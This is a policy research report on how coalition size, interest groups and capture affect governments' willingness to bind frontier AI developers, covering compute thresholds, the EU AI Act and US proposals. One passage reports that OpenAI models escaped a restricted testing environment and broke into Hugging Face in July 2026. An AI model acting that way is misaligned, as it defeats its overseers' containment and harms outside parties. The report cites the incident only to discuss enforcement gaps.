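# How domestic politics shapes national willingness to adopt binding rules for frontier AI training

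## What binding rules for frontier AI training are, and what has to be explained

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time, usually trained with a very large amount of computing. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few other companies build such models, and governments have responded to them differently since 2023. The European Union has put legal duties on the developers. The US federal government relies mainly on promises. In September 2026, six technology executives signed an accord with President Donald Trump. The accord is voluntary and consists largely of measures such as internal and external safety audits, the Associated Press reported in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). Other governments have issued guidance or done nothing.

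In this report, a binding rule means a legal duty on a developer that the state can enforce with a penalty or an order. The question is how far domestic politics explains why some governments have adopted such rules and others have not. Domestic politics here covers how many supporters a government needs to stay in office, who those supporters are, and what firms and voters press it to do.

### Training runs, and why rules attach to them

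In a training run, a developer feeds huge amounts of text and other data through a neural network on thousands of specialised chips. The chips adjust the network's numerical settings, called weights, until it predicts the next piece of text well. After this pretraining, the developer changes how the model behaves through post-training, which uses worked examples, human ratings and reinforcement learning. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 Nvidia chips for 90 to 100 days, according to leaked data cited in *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, from the newsletter Transformer. Regulators measure the size of a run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps, such as a multiplication. According to Transformer, an ordinary laptop would take 30 million years to perform 10^27 FLOP, so it would take about 300,000 years to perform 10^25.

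*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) makes the usual case for regulating at the training stage. Developers often learn what a model can do only after they have trained or released it, and by then someone may have stolen the weights or done harm. But they know in advance how much computing a training run will use. A frontier run also needs scarce chips and a very large data centre, which makes it hard to hide, and only five to ten companies carry out runs of that size. Belfield compares the supply chain with that of nuclear technology, where each dual-use good controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have one to three. He acknowledges that his argument assumes more computing will keep producing better models.

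A rule on training takes effect before the model exists or while it is being trained. The developer might have to notify the state of a planned run, submit a risk assessment, or wait for approval, as a company does before a rocket launch. A rule on release takes effect when the developer wants to offer the finished model to others. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft of this kind. A rule on use puts the duties on whoever applies the model, for instance to decide on loans or job applications. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) uses a 2025 Texas bill, HB 1709, as its example of this approach.

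In practice, much of the regulation of frontier training is regulation of release, with training used to decide which models are covered. The main example is the EU's AI Act, which singles out the largest models by the computing used to train them. But the definition of a general-purpose model behind Article 51 excludes models in research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's technology chief, maintains that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle, as Arab48 reported in *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). That claim was tested in July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped a restricted testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The *New York Times* found that the breach fell in a murky area for enforcement because the Act generally exempts testing before release,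 according to Uuk's summary in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026). Both accounts are probably right in part. A developer that intends to sell a model in Europe has to evaluate it and manage its risks, but a model that never leaves the company is much harder for the Commission to reach.

### Evaluation, reporting and licensing

Mandatory evaluation is a duty to test a model for dangerous capabilities or failures, or to have someone else test or audit it. The AI Act requires developers of models "with systemic risk" to carry out evaluations and adversarial tests, which Arab48 explains as organised attempts to find weaknesses and ways of misusing the model. Developers must also reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack. These duties apply even if the model is published under an open licence.

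Compute reporting is a duty to tell the state about training runs or computing clusters above a set size. The United States had such a duty from October 2023, when President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, until January 2025, when Trump revoked the order. Developers had to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, and companies hosting clusters had to report those that could perform more than 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of that size running at full speed would complete 10^26 operations in about twelve days. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), neither the American order nor the EU AI Act created an independent technical means of checking the figures that developers report or finding runs that they leave out.

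Licensing requires a developer to get official permission before training or releasing a model. The clearest example is a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. It would ban "superintelligence". Companies would also need authorisation to develop other advanced models and separate approval to deploy them, according to *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* in Tom's Guide. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that, under the draft, the head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would define "advanced" and could change the definition over time. Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed licensing companies instead of training runs. Her framework, which is not yet a bill, would require AI companies to hold a charter modelled on those of national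 banks, with congressional approval for any company worth $1 billion or more, according to *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026).

No country appears to require developers by law to obtain a licence before training. The AI Act has no approval step before a training run. The United States has no comprehensive federal AI statute, as Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026) note in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, a comparison of eight jurisdictions. Belfield expected in 2024 that pre-approval might one day grow out of a duty to notify, but in late 2026 pre-approval still seems to exist only in proposals. These observations cover only published law. A state that owns the developer or decides who gets the chips can stop a run without a licensing statute, and outsiders might never hear of it.

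### Compute thresholds

Most of these rules need a threshold that separates frontier developers from everyone else, and legislators have usually set it in training compute. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk. In the United States the more usual figure is 10^26 FLOP. Executive Order 14110 used it, as did SB 1047, a California bill vetoed in September 2024. Later versions of SB 1047 added a second threshold of at least $100 million in computing costs. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) notes that the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Framework also used 10^26 FLOP to identify "controlled models".

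The tenfold difference between the two thresholds greatly affects how many developers they cover. The research institute Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10^25 FLOP. Only two of them have estimates above 10^26, xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and Epoch AI labels the Claude figure speculative. The 33 models come from twelve developers, of which seven are American, three are Chinese and one is Saudi. Only Mistral is from the European Union, which set the lower threshold. The number of developers covered matters politically because each one has a reason to lobby against the rule.

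The list stops around the middle of 2025, and both counts must be higher now. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate it grows tenfold in roughly seventeen months, so setting a threshold at 10^26 instead of 10^25 delays when frontier models reach it by only that long. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with scenarios from 10 to 80. Thirty is about as many as the European threshold of 10^25 had covered by mid-2025. Kumar and Manning forecast 103 to 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028 and 45 to 148 above 10^26. On those numbers, the gap in coverage shrinks to a factor of about two as frontier compute rises further above both thresholds.

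These projections date from 2025 and may be too high. Developers have since shifted effort toward post-training, and Transformer reports that GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than its predecessor. Even so, the European threshold already looks out of date. The experts who drafted the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice wrote on artificialintelligenceact.eu that they had assumed the chapter would apply to only 5 to 15 providers. In April, Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months and found that the Commission had not committed to updating it.

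A more basic objection is that training compute is a poor measure of danger. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that no research identifies 10^26 FLOP as the point where catastrophic risk begins, and that supporters of the threshold mostly defended it as a rough proxy. In September 2024, the month SB 1047 was vetoed, OpenAI released a first version of o1, which gets much of its ability from compute used when it answers. It also released o1-mini, a small model that outperformed many frontier models at coding and would almost certainly have fallen outside the bill. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives an illustration in which a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in one design takes 10^24 in another that uses more compute on each answer.

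Other triggers are possible. Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate any company whose annual spending on AI research passes a set amount, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) considers a model's number of commercial users. Neither has replaced compute so far. I suspect this is for the reason Belfield gives, that a regulator can apply a compute threshold before anybody knows what the model can do.

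### A scale of bindingness

Ranking governments' instruments by strength makes the governments easier to compare. The scale below is original to this report.

| Step | What the state has | Example | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No rule | California's SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024, so it created no duty |
| 1 | Voluntary pledge | White House accord | Signed September 2026 |
| 2 | Mandatory disclosure or reporting | US Executive Order 14110 | In force October 2023 to January 2025 |
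| 3 | Mandatory evaluation or audit | EU AI Act, duties for systemic-risk models | Applicable since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| 4 | Power to block or license | EU AI Act, Commission's power to restrict market access | In force since 2 August 2026 |

Each government is placed at the highest step it has in force. The EU is on step 4 because the Commission can now restrict a model's access to the market and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. These powers do not let the Commission forbid a training run. The scale ranks the kind of power a government has, not how many firms its rules cover, and the steps may not be evenly spaced. A government can also pass a statute and still rank low. Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 relies on guidance, information requests and public disclosure,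 without penalties for private firms, so it is closer to a pledge than to a binding rule.

### What counts as willingness

A government's willingness to regulate AI can mean what it says, what it enacts, what it enforces, or what it would accept in a treaty, and these often differ. Trump has dismissed the existential risks of AI as a "hoax", according to Uuk's newsletter, but has also signed a safety accord. In Congress, members of both parties back bills on frontier models, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain because Democrats will control Congress from January while a Republican holds the White House.

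The EU has enacted binding rules but has only begun to enforce them. Days before the Commission's new enforcement powers began, its evaluation unit had 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). In late August the Commission asked more than 30 companies for information about their safety measures, and by October it was reviewing their replies. Arab48 notes that such requests do not in themselves establish a violation.

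Governments also differ on treaties. The EU has backed an initiative by Finland and Norway, with 20 other signatories, for an international body to monitor AI safety, while the US government resists international regulation. Researchers' proposals go much further than anything governments have endorsed. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight of them, four of which would ban training above a set amount of compute, with limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP.

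This report measures a government's willingness by the rules it has enacted, recorded as its step on the scale. Statements are weaker evidence because they are easy to make. Enforcement would be the better test, but the EU's power to fine model developers dates only from August 2026, so the record is too short to compare countries. The report therefore uses enforcement only to check whether an enacted rule has any force. Enactment can understate willingness, because a government might refuse to bind its own firms alone but agree to do so if its rivals were bound as well.

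### The puzzle

The form of elections does not by itself explain how far governments go towards binding AI rules, because governments with similar electoral systems have made different choices. South Korea and Japan both elect most members of their main legislative chamber in single-member districts and the rest from party lists, yet South Korea has a comprehensive AI statute and Japan has an act without penalties for private firms. US state legislators and members of Congress are elected in much the same way, but states have passed binding AI rules while Congress has passed no comprehensive ones. Governments without competitive elections also differ. China has imposed binding rules on generative AI, whereas the Gulf monarchies have leaned towards strategies and investment.

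Some of this variation may have little to do with domestic politics. A government competing with rivals may hold back for fear that its firms will fall behind. According to *New York Times* reporting cited in Uuk's newsletter, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen and her commissioners were still undecided on tougher rules, partly because such rules could hurt Europe economically and geopolitically if other countries did not follow. Technical capacity also differs. Prabhakar and colleagues observe that a state with substantial public computing can support independent testing directly, while one that depends on imported hardware and foreign cloud providers faces different constraints. Governments also copy one another. By September 2024 Belfield could already cite compute triggers in the American order, the European Act and a draft Chinese law, and a country that borrows a neighbour's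 text may end up with equally binding rules whatever its own voters and firms wanted.

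## Selectorate theory: how the size and make-up of a government's support affects policy

Selectorate theory explains policy by what a leader has to do to stay in office. It describes a political system by the sizes of two groups rather than by labels such as "democracy" and "autocracy". The selectorate (S) is everyone who has a formal say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition (W) is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader must keep. In a mass democracy, the selectorate is the electorate, and the electoral rules determine how large a coalition the leader needs. In a one-party state, the selectorate may be the party's members, while the coalition is a small group of powerful people.

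Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow, Siverson and Smith (2002) argue in *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* that leaders who need few supporters reward them with private goods, such as monopolies, contracts and bribes, which can be given to chosen people. Leaders who need many supporters rely more on public goods, such as national security and the rule of law, which reach everyone. Applied to AI, the argument suggests that governments that need many supporters should be more willing to bind developers, since safety benefits everyone while AI companies' profits reach only some people. Whether that follows depends on who receives the profits, how much the rule slows growth, and how soon the safety benefits appear.

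### The budget and the two kinds of goods

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues start with a leader who has $1,000 and can either spend it all on a public good worth $20 to each person or divide it among her coalition. In a coalition of 10, each member could receive $100 and would prefer the money, but in a coalition of 100, each could receive only $10 and would prefer the public good. Members prefer the money only when the coalition has fewer than 50 people, because an equal share is then more than $20.

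The full model lets the leader mix the two. In each round she has a budget R. She chooses a quantity x of public goods, at a price p per unit, and an amount g of private goods for each member of her coalition. Her spending has to satisfy

px + Wg ≤ R

and she keeps whatever is left for her own purposes. Every resident enjoys x, but only coalition members receive g. A unit of g costs her W units of budget, because she has to give one to every member.

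Members get satisfaction V(x, g) from the two goods, and each extra unit adds less than the one before. Write V_x for the satisfaction from one more unit of public goods and V_g for the satisfaction from one more unit of private goods. The leader gets the most support for her money when

V_x / p = V_g / W

At that point, another dollar gives each coalition member the same satisfaction whether the leader spends it on private or public goods. As the size of the winning coalition (W) grows, each dollar of private goods is split among more people, so the leader shifts spending towards public goods.

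A simple case shows how fast the mix changes. Let satisfaction be √x + √g and let p = 1. The condition then becomes √x = W√g, so x = W²g. Spending on public goods is W²g and spending on private goods is Wg, which makes the public share of spending

W² / (W² + W) = W / (W + 1)

A leader with one supporter spends 50% on public goods, a leader with four spends 80%, and a leader with 100 spends 99%. The exact figures depend on the square roots, but the general result is that the share rises with the number of supporters. Lecture slides from the University of Chicago (2023) summarize the result for small coalitions as "good policy is bad politics".

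Most policies provide a mix of public and private goods. National defence protects everyone, but it also enriches contractors, especially if the government gives contracts to cronies instead of putting them out to bid. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also cite Robert Bates's work on African agriculture. Governments there paid all farmers less than the world price for their crops, then offered cheap loans, fertiliser and irrigation, which they could direct to the farmers who supported them. Similarly, an AI licensing system might protect the public from dangerous models, but it would also let officials grant licences as favours.

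### Why supporters stay with the leader

The leader faces a challenger in every round. She names her coalition and announces what she will provide, then the challenger does the same, and the members of the selectorate choose between them. She loses office only if fewer than W members of her coalition stay with her and at least W members of the challenger's coalition choose him.

The challenger is at a disadvantage because of affinity, the model's term for how much each member of the selectorate likes or dislikes each candidate. These preferences are slight, and the reasons for them range from friendship to ideology. Everyone knows who likes the leader, but nobody knows who likes the challenger until he takes office. He then rebuilds his coalition from the people who like him most, so someone who helps him win has only a W/S chance of a place in it.

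To see what this does to a supporter's choice, let v be the value of a round to a member of the leader's coalition, and let u be the value to someone who gets only her public goods. Let v_R be what the challenger can offer a member by spending the whole budget at once. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight people put on the next round compared with this one. When affinities are very small, a member stays with the leader if

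v ≥ (1 − δ)v_R + δ[(W/S)v + (1 − W/S)u]

The same condition can be written as

v_R − v ≤ [δ/(1 − δ)] × (1 − W/S) × (v − u)

The left side is what the member gains this round by defecting. The right side is what the member expects to lose, which is the chance of exclusion times the value of the lost private goods, summed over all later rounds. The leader spends just enough to make the two sides equal.

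The table below extends the √x + √g example with δ = 0.9. The systems are invented and small, so the arithmetic is easy to check.

| System | W | S | Public-goods share of spending | Share of the budget the leader must spend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Royal court or junta | 4 | 8 | 80% | 28% |
| Autocracy with a mass party | 4 | 100 | 80% | 13% |
| Democracy | 50 | 100 | 98% | 84% |

The court and the mass-party autocracy have coalitions of the same size and the same mix of goods. But the autocrat can draw replacements from 96 other people, so her supporters have more to fear from a change of leader. They accept about half as much as the court's supporters, and she keeps 87% of the budget. The democratic leader has to offer much more for the same loyalty. A defector there has an even chance of a place in the next coalition and would lose little by missing it, since nearly all the spending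 goes on public goods.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues therefore expect leaders with small coalitions to last longer, partly because these leaders can use the money they hold back to buy off supporters in a crisis. The researchers report that autocrats on average stay in office about twice as long as democratic leaders.

In the model, patient citizens get less from their government. If δ falls from 0.9 to 0.5, the leader in the middle row of the table has to spend 70% of her budget instead of 13%, because her supporters care less about what they might lose later. This result can't be applied to protection from distant risks, because every good in the model arrives in the round in which the leader pays for it.

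The predictions about W also reverse when a leader formally needs more than about half of the selectorate (W greater than (S + 1)/2). She can then survive with only S − W + 1 supporters, enough to deny a challenger a coalition. With S = 100 and W = 60, she needs 41. If W rises to 80, she needs only 21, and she shifts back towards private goods. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues think such systems are rare. The condition concerns the votes needed to keep office, which may differ from the votes needed to pass a law.

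### An AI rule in the model

No published work appears to apply selectorate theory directly to binding rules for frontier AI. *The Veto Variable* (2026) mentions the theory only as an analogy, in an argument about whether an AI system's goals would leave human override intact. *On Selectorate Theory and the Narrowing Window*, a short post on an effective altruism forum, addresses the reverse effect, arguing that AI will reduce the number of supporters a ruler needs. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) considers the incentives that officials, lobbyists and politicians involved in AI regulation would have, but it draws on public choice economics, a broader tradition. McIlvaney's undergraduate thesis (2025) compared national AI policies with an index of electoral democracy rather than with coalition size, and its sample was too small to support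 a conclusion.

The application here is therefore an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose a government is considering a binding rule on frontier training. The rule would give each resident a safety benefit b and cost each resident an amount c in lost growth. It would also destroy industry rents of L in total. Rents are profits above the normal return, in this case the extra profits that developers make while no rule constrains them. Assume that the coalition receives all of these rents in equal shares, through dividends, contracts, well-paid jobs or donations. Each member then gains b, loses c and loses L/W, so members favour the rule if

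b − c > L/W

With b = 2, c = 0 and L = 100, they gain once W exceeds 50. As in the $1,000 example, each member's share of a fixed sum shrinks as the coalition grows, while the safety benefit remains worth 2 to each member.

Changing the other numbers can matter as much as changing W.

| Case | b | c | L | Coalition members gain if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 2 | 0 | 100 | W is above 50 |
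| The rule slows growth somewhat | 2 | 1 | 100 | W is above 100 |
| Half of the danger comes from models trained abroad | 1 | 0 | 100 | W is above 100 |
| The growth cost exceeds the safety benefit | 2 | 3 | 100 | Never |
| The country has no frontier industry | 2 | 0 | 0 | Always |
| A useless licence protects existing firms | 0 | 2 | −100 | W is below 50 |

The case with no frontier industry shows how comparisons between countries can mislead. A government with few domestic developers has few rents to lose, so it may adopt a rule more easily than a government with many, even if both need the same number of supporters. The European Union has far fewer frontier developers than the United States, so its stricter rules could be due to the difference in L rather than the size of European coalitions.

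In the last case, the rule does not improve safety and costs every resident 2, but it shields existing firms from competition, which raises their rents by 100. A small coalition that shares those rents gains from the rule, while a large coalition loses. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues list state-granted monopolies among the private goods leaders use, and a badly designed licence can have a similar effect. A strongly binding rule could therefore come from a government with either a small or a large coalition, and inferring which requires knowing who profits from the rule.

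The illustration also leaves out the leader's own payoff, which is part of the original model, and covers only whether her coalition gains. If she owns shares in the industry or takes a cut of its profits, she may refuse a rule that her coalition would accept.

### When a few members hold the rents

So far every coalition member has had an equal share of the rents, which is unrealistic for an industry with a handful of frontier companies. The basic selectorate model cannot represent unequal shares, because it gives all members of the selectorate the same tastes and weight, and pays all coalition members equally. To show the effect of the coalition's make-up, we keep b = 2, c = 0 and L = 100, and fix W at 100.

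If all 100 members share the rents equally, each loses 1 and gains 2, for a net gain of 1. If instead 20 members hold all the rents, each of them loses 5 and gains 2, for a net loss of 3, while the other 80 lose nothing and gain 2 each. The coalition as a whole still gains 100, but the 20 can block the rule if the leader needs the support of all 100 members.

The government could pay the 20 to accept the rule. They lose 60 in total and the other 80 gain 160, so a payment of 60 would leave nobody in the coalition worse off. If the 80 split the cost evenly, each would pay 0.75 and still be 1.25 better off. The payment could be cash, a subsidy, a government contract, or federal preemption of stricter state laws. The 20 would probably want it in the same statute as the rule, because a promise to compensate them later depends on the leader staying in office and keeping her word.

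A larger coalition makes it easier for the winners to compensate the losers, but it does not remove the losers' objection. With W = 10,000 and the same 20 members holding the rents, each of the 20 still loses 3. The compensation needed is still 60, but that is now 0.3% of what the other members gain, compared with 37.5% when W was 100. The holders of the rents lose from this rule whenever there are fewer than 50 of them, whatever the value of W.

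This conclusion depends on the leader needing all 100 members. In the original model, the support of any W members of the selectorate is enough to keep her in power, so she could replace the 20 with other members who would enjoy the safety and lose nothing. Firms can block a rule only if they give the leader something she cannot easily get elsewhere. That might be campaign money, jobs in a district that decides elections, or control of chips and data centres that the army wants. AI developers probably have some of this leverage in the countries where they are large, but the model offers no way to measure it. Theories of interest groups deal with that question more directly.

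### Where coalition size predicts little

Democracies have such large coalitions that the simple formula gives almost the same public-goods share for all of them. A prime minister who needs half the seats in parliament, and half the votes in each of those districts, can govern with the support of about a quarter of the voters. A directly elected president facing one opponent needs about half. Suppose the coalition size, W, is therefore 10 million in a parliamentary country and 20 million in a presidential one. With p = 1, the formula W/(W + 1) gives a public-goods share of more than 99.9999% in both.

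The result changes if public goods cost more in a larger country, which is plausible for schools or roads. If their price is p, the share of spending that goes to public goods is W/(W + p). When p is 10 million, the first country spends 50% on public goods and the second 67%. An AI rule is probably closer to the low-price case, though, because testing a model costs about the same whatever the country's population. If so, coalition size should explain little of the difference between, say, South Korea and Japan, whose different choices must come from who is in the coalition, what people there want, or something outside the theory.

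The theory also predicts little about governments with small coalitions. The autocrat in the earlier table keeps 87% of her budget and can spend it on whatever she likes. If she worries that AI could threaten her rule, or wants control over the companies, she can easily regulate them, because her supporters are too replaceable to object. Binding rules in a country with a small coalition would therefore be evidence neither for nor against the model.

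A later version of the theory, in Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, adds the threat of revolution. A leader facing that threat may provide more public goods to calm people down, or she may suppress public goods that help opponents organise, such as freedom of assembly and of information. Her choice depends partly on where the government gets its revenue. A rule on what chatbots may tell people could suppress information in this way, in which case a small-coalition leader would have more reason to adopt it than the basic model implies.

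Some critics doubt the theory's basic prediction that leaders of inclusive regimes rely on public goods. Arena and Nicoletti (2014), in *Selectorate theory, the democratic peace, and public goods provision*, built simple models from the theory's core assumptions and found that this prediction does not clearly follow. Such leaders may be more likely to provide club goods, which benefit a group and exclude everyone else. A democratic government might therefore favour the regions that host data centres, or the industries that use AI most, and still keep a majority. The statistical evidence is also disputed. Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, found that the theory's original tests used a technique that biased the results.

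### Safety and growth are both public goods

The AI illustration treats safety as the public good and industry profits as the private one. But faster growth, better medicine and a stronger military also benefit people outside the coalition, so a government weighing safety against growth is choosing between two public goods. W has no bearing on that choice, because it affects only the term L/W in the formula. If c is greater than b, no coalition is large enough to produce the rule, because every member would lose from it even if their share of the rents were close to zero.

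People can reasonably disagree about whether c is greater than b. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives reasons to think that both could be very large. It cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which just over half saw at least a 10% chance that humans fail to control advanced AI and suffer extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. The same paper argues that, once robots can build factories, a country that waived its permitting rules and grew as fast as possible would soon account for most of the world's industry. A coalition member who accepted both claims would have strong reasons both for and against binding rules.

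Small differences of opinion about how much a rule reduces risk can change whether a coalition supports it. Suppose a disaster would cost each resident 100, and a rule has c = 1 and L = 100. If the coalition's members think the rule cuts the chance of disaster by two percentage points, they put b at 2 and gain from the rule once W exceeds 100. If they think it cuts the chance by only half a point, they put b at 0.5, which is less than the growth cost, and would reject the rule at any coalition size. Surveys of the overall danger do not show which estimate people hold, because people who agree about the danger can disagree about how much a particular rule would reduce it.

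The difficulty is worse because the analyst decides which good to call public. An analyst who treats safety as the public good will expect large-coalition governments to regulate, and one who treats growth as the public good will expect them to refuse, so selectorate theory can seem to explain either result. A reviewer for the Independent Institute found the analysis in the theory's main book persuasive but similarly complained that it sometimes seemed to fit historical events to the model after the fact. A fair test would measure what coalition members believe about b and c before looking at what their government did.

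### Benefits that arrive late

A rule burdens developers as soon as it takes effect, but the accident it prevents might have happened years later. A leader also cannot easily claim credit for preventing it. *Winning Coalition Size, State Capacity, and Time Horizons*, a study of environmental policy, argues that leaders with short horizons are unlikely to invest in public goods that take a long time to provide. This makes selectorate theory harder to apply to AI, because the leaders who, under the theory, should care most about public goods can also expect the shortest time in office.

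In the starting case, suppose the safety benefit arrives after five years, and coalition members credit a leader only for benefits that arrive while she holds office. A leader with a 25% chance of losing office each year has a 24% chance of lasting that long, so the benefit is worth 0.47 to her instead of 2, and she needs a coalition of at least 211 instead of 51. A leader with half the annual risk, and so twice the average tenure, has a 51% chance of lasting five years, so the benefit is worth 1.03 to her and she needs a coalition of at least 98.

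A democracy with millions in the coalition easily meets a threshold of 211, but the delay matters when the rule also reduces growth. If the rule reduces growth by 0.5 per resident from the start, the leader with the shorter tenure has no reason to adopt it at any coalition size, since the benefit of 0.47 is smaller than the loss. The leader with the longer tenure would still adopt it with a coalition of 191 or more. So a secure leader with a small coalition might accept a slow-acting rule that a leader with a large coalition refuses, which is the opposite of what the basic model predicts.

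The objection depends on how voters give credit. If they reward a leader for passing a safety law without waiting to see what it prevents, her short tenure does not matter. Parties also outlast their leaders, so they have some reason to care about what happens after the next election. A frightening incident could also make the benefit, b, seem immediate to voters.

*Winning Coalition Size, State Capacity, and Time Horizons* adds that many public goods require a state that can plan, legislate and carry out its laws. A government with a large coalition and a long time horizon might still gain little from a rule it cannot enforce. To enforce rules on frontier AI training, a state needs people who can evaluate frontier models, and even the European Commission has few of them. Where the state lacks that ability, b is small, and the coalition has less reason to accept any cost.

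*Political Life Cycles*, by Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita, found that leaders provide fewer public goods the longer they stay in power, while private goods make up a growing share of what supporters receive. A secure leader therefore doesn't necessarily use her time to invest in public goods. A leader who expects another ten years in office has a reason to care about slow-moving risks, but one who has already served twenty may have learned to stay in power by giving private goods to a few supporters.

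## Other models: interest groups, veto players, rival states and simulated politicians

Selectorate theory cannot measure how much leverage a handful of AI companies has over a government. Interest-group theories start with this kind of leverage. Other models count the people who must consent to a law, or treat each country as a single player watching its rivals. Most of this work predates frontier AI, and the models that deal with AI directly rely largely on assumed numbers.

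### Small groups with much at stake

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that people who share an interest often fail to act on it. If a group wins a law, even members who did nothing benefit, so each has a reason to leave the work to others. This problem is worst in large groups whose members each have little to gain. In a small group, one member may gain enough from the law to justify paying for the whole campaign alone.

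Suppose a rule on frontier training would cost five companies $200 million each and give 100 million citizens a safety benefit worth $20 each. The benefits total $2 billion, twice the costs. A $10 million lobbying campaign that raises the chance of defeating the rule by ten percentage points is worth $20 million to each company, so any one of them would pay for it alone. An equally effective campaign for the rule is worth $200 million to the citizens together but only $2 to each of them. A citizen who contributes $2 changes almost nothing, and gets the protection anyway if others pay.

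Large groups do sometimes organise. Olson argued that they do so by offering members something outsiders can't have, such as insurance or professional services. A rich donor who cares about the issue can also pay for everyone else. Olson's theory predicts how hard companies will lobby, but not whether they will oppose any rule or seek one that shields them from competition.

### Regulation as a race

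Callander (2025), in *Regulating AI*, adds time to Olson's argument. If a technology is stable and well understood, a government can write the best rule before the industry grows strong, but with AI the government doesn't yet know the best rule. Callander assumes that the government learns about harms mainly by watching people use the technology, so its knowledge grows along with the industry and the industry's political power. By the time a policymaker knows what to require, she may no longer be able to impose it.

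That power rests on delivering votes, directly or indirectly, and Callander gives it four sources:

- Numbers: how many voters work in the industry or its supply chain.
- Message: how sympathetic the public is to the industry.
- Money: what the industry can spend on politics.
- Coverage: where its votes are, given the electoral rules.

An industry can be rich and still lack some of these. A frontier developer employs few people compared with a carmaker, so its workforce brings it few votes. Data centres might add coverage if they are in closely contested districts. Callander cites the crypto industry as a cautionary example, because it used the enormous market value of its largest firms to become the biggest political contributor in the 2024 US elections.

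Slower growth helps the policymaker if her knowledge depends on accumulated experience, but not if it depends only on the industry's size, because then slower growth delays her knowledge and the industry's power equally. For example, an industry might start at size 1, double every year, and be able to block regulation once it reaches 16. It would spend a year each at sizes 1, 2, 4 and 8, which would give the policymaker 15 units of experience. An industry that doubled every two years would spend twice as long at each size and give her 30. If she needs 20 units to write a good rule, she would get them before the industry could block it only in the slower-growing case.

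Economists have also studied when a government should regulate under this kind of uncertainty, and Callander summarises three papers from 2024. Acemoglu and Lensman's work supports waiting to learn about harms before letting the industry grow, if researchers can learn about them in a laboratory. Gans works out when a government should let the industry grow despite the risks, and finds cases where it should speed up growth to learn sooner. Callander and Li suppose that developers know more about the harms than the government does. They find that the government struggles to get this information from profit-seeking firms, and that competition between the firms makes this harder. Callander's objection to all three papers is that a policymaker who learns in time may still lack the power to act.

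Early entrants can also use their political power against competitors by lobbying for technical standards that suit their own approach. Later entrants then have a reason to copy that approach, even if a different one would be better. A binding rule adopted late in the race could therefore reflect the industry's strength.

There is disagreement over how permanent the industry's advantage would be. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) lists ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, and rates the influence of AI companies as reversible but society's dependence on AI as "difficult" to reverse. Barnett also expects company influence to worsen that dependence, so a government that tolerates this influence for long enough may end up with a dependence that it cannot easily undo.

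### Independent agencies and capture

One of Callander's two remedies is to keep the industry's market power out of politics by giving an independent agency authority over AI. In the United States, a bill to overrule the agency would usually need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so the industry could not easily get one passed with only a bare majority on its side. Callander raises the objection of regulatory capture. Instead of lobbying Congress, the industry could try to influence the agency, which depends on the companies for information and perhaps for staff.

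Callander suggests creating a new AI agency before the industry becomes powerful, or clearly assigning the job to one existing agency, which would stop companies from shopping among agencies for the friendliest one. Legislators could also decide in advance whether lawyers, economists or engineers should run the agency. None of these steps removes the danger of capture, and an agency that regulates only one industry may be easier to capture than one that regulates many.

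Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* rejects a central government regulator on practical and political-economy grounds. Regulatory capture is a familiar political-economy problem. Under Ball's proposal, the government would authorise several private bodies to certify developers. Developers could choose whether to join, and those certified would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models. The bodies would compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking compliance.

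Competition among certifiers would make it harder for the industry to control all oversight by capturing one office. But developers would choose their own certifier, which gives each certifier a reason to be lenient. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against this, and the government would supervise the certifiers, though an industry strong enough to capture a regulator might also capture the supervisor. Since developers could refuse to join, the scheme would rank near step 1 on the bindingness scale.

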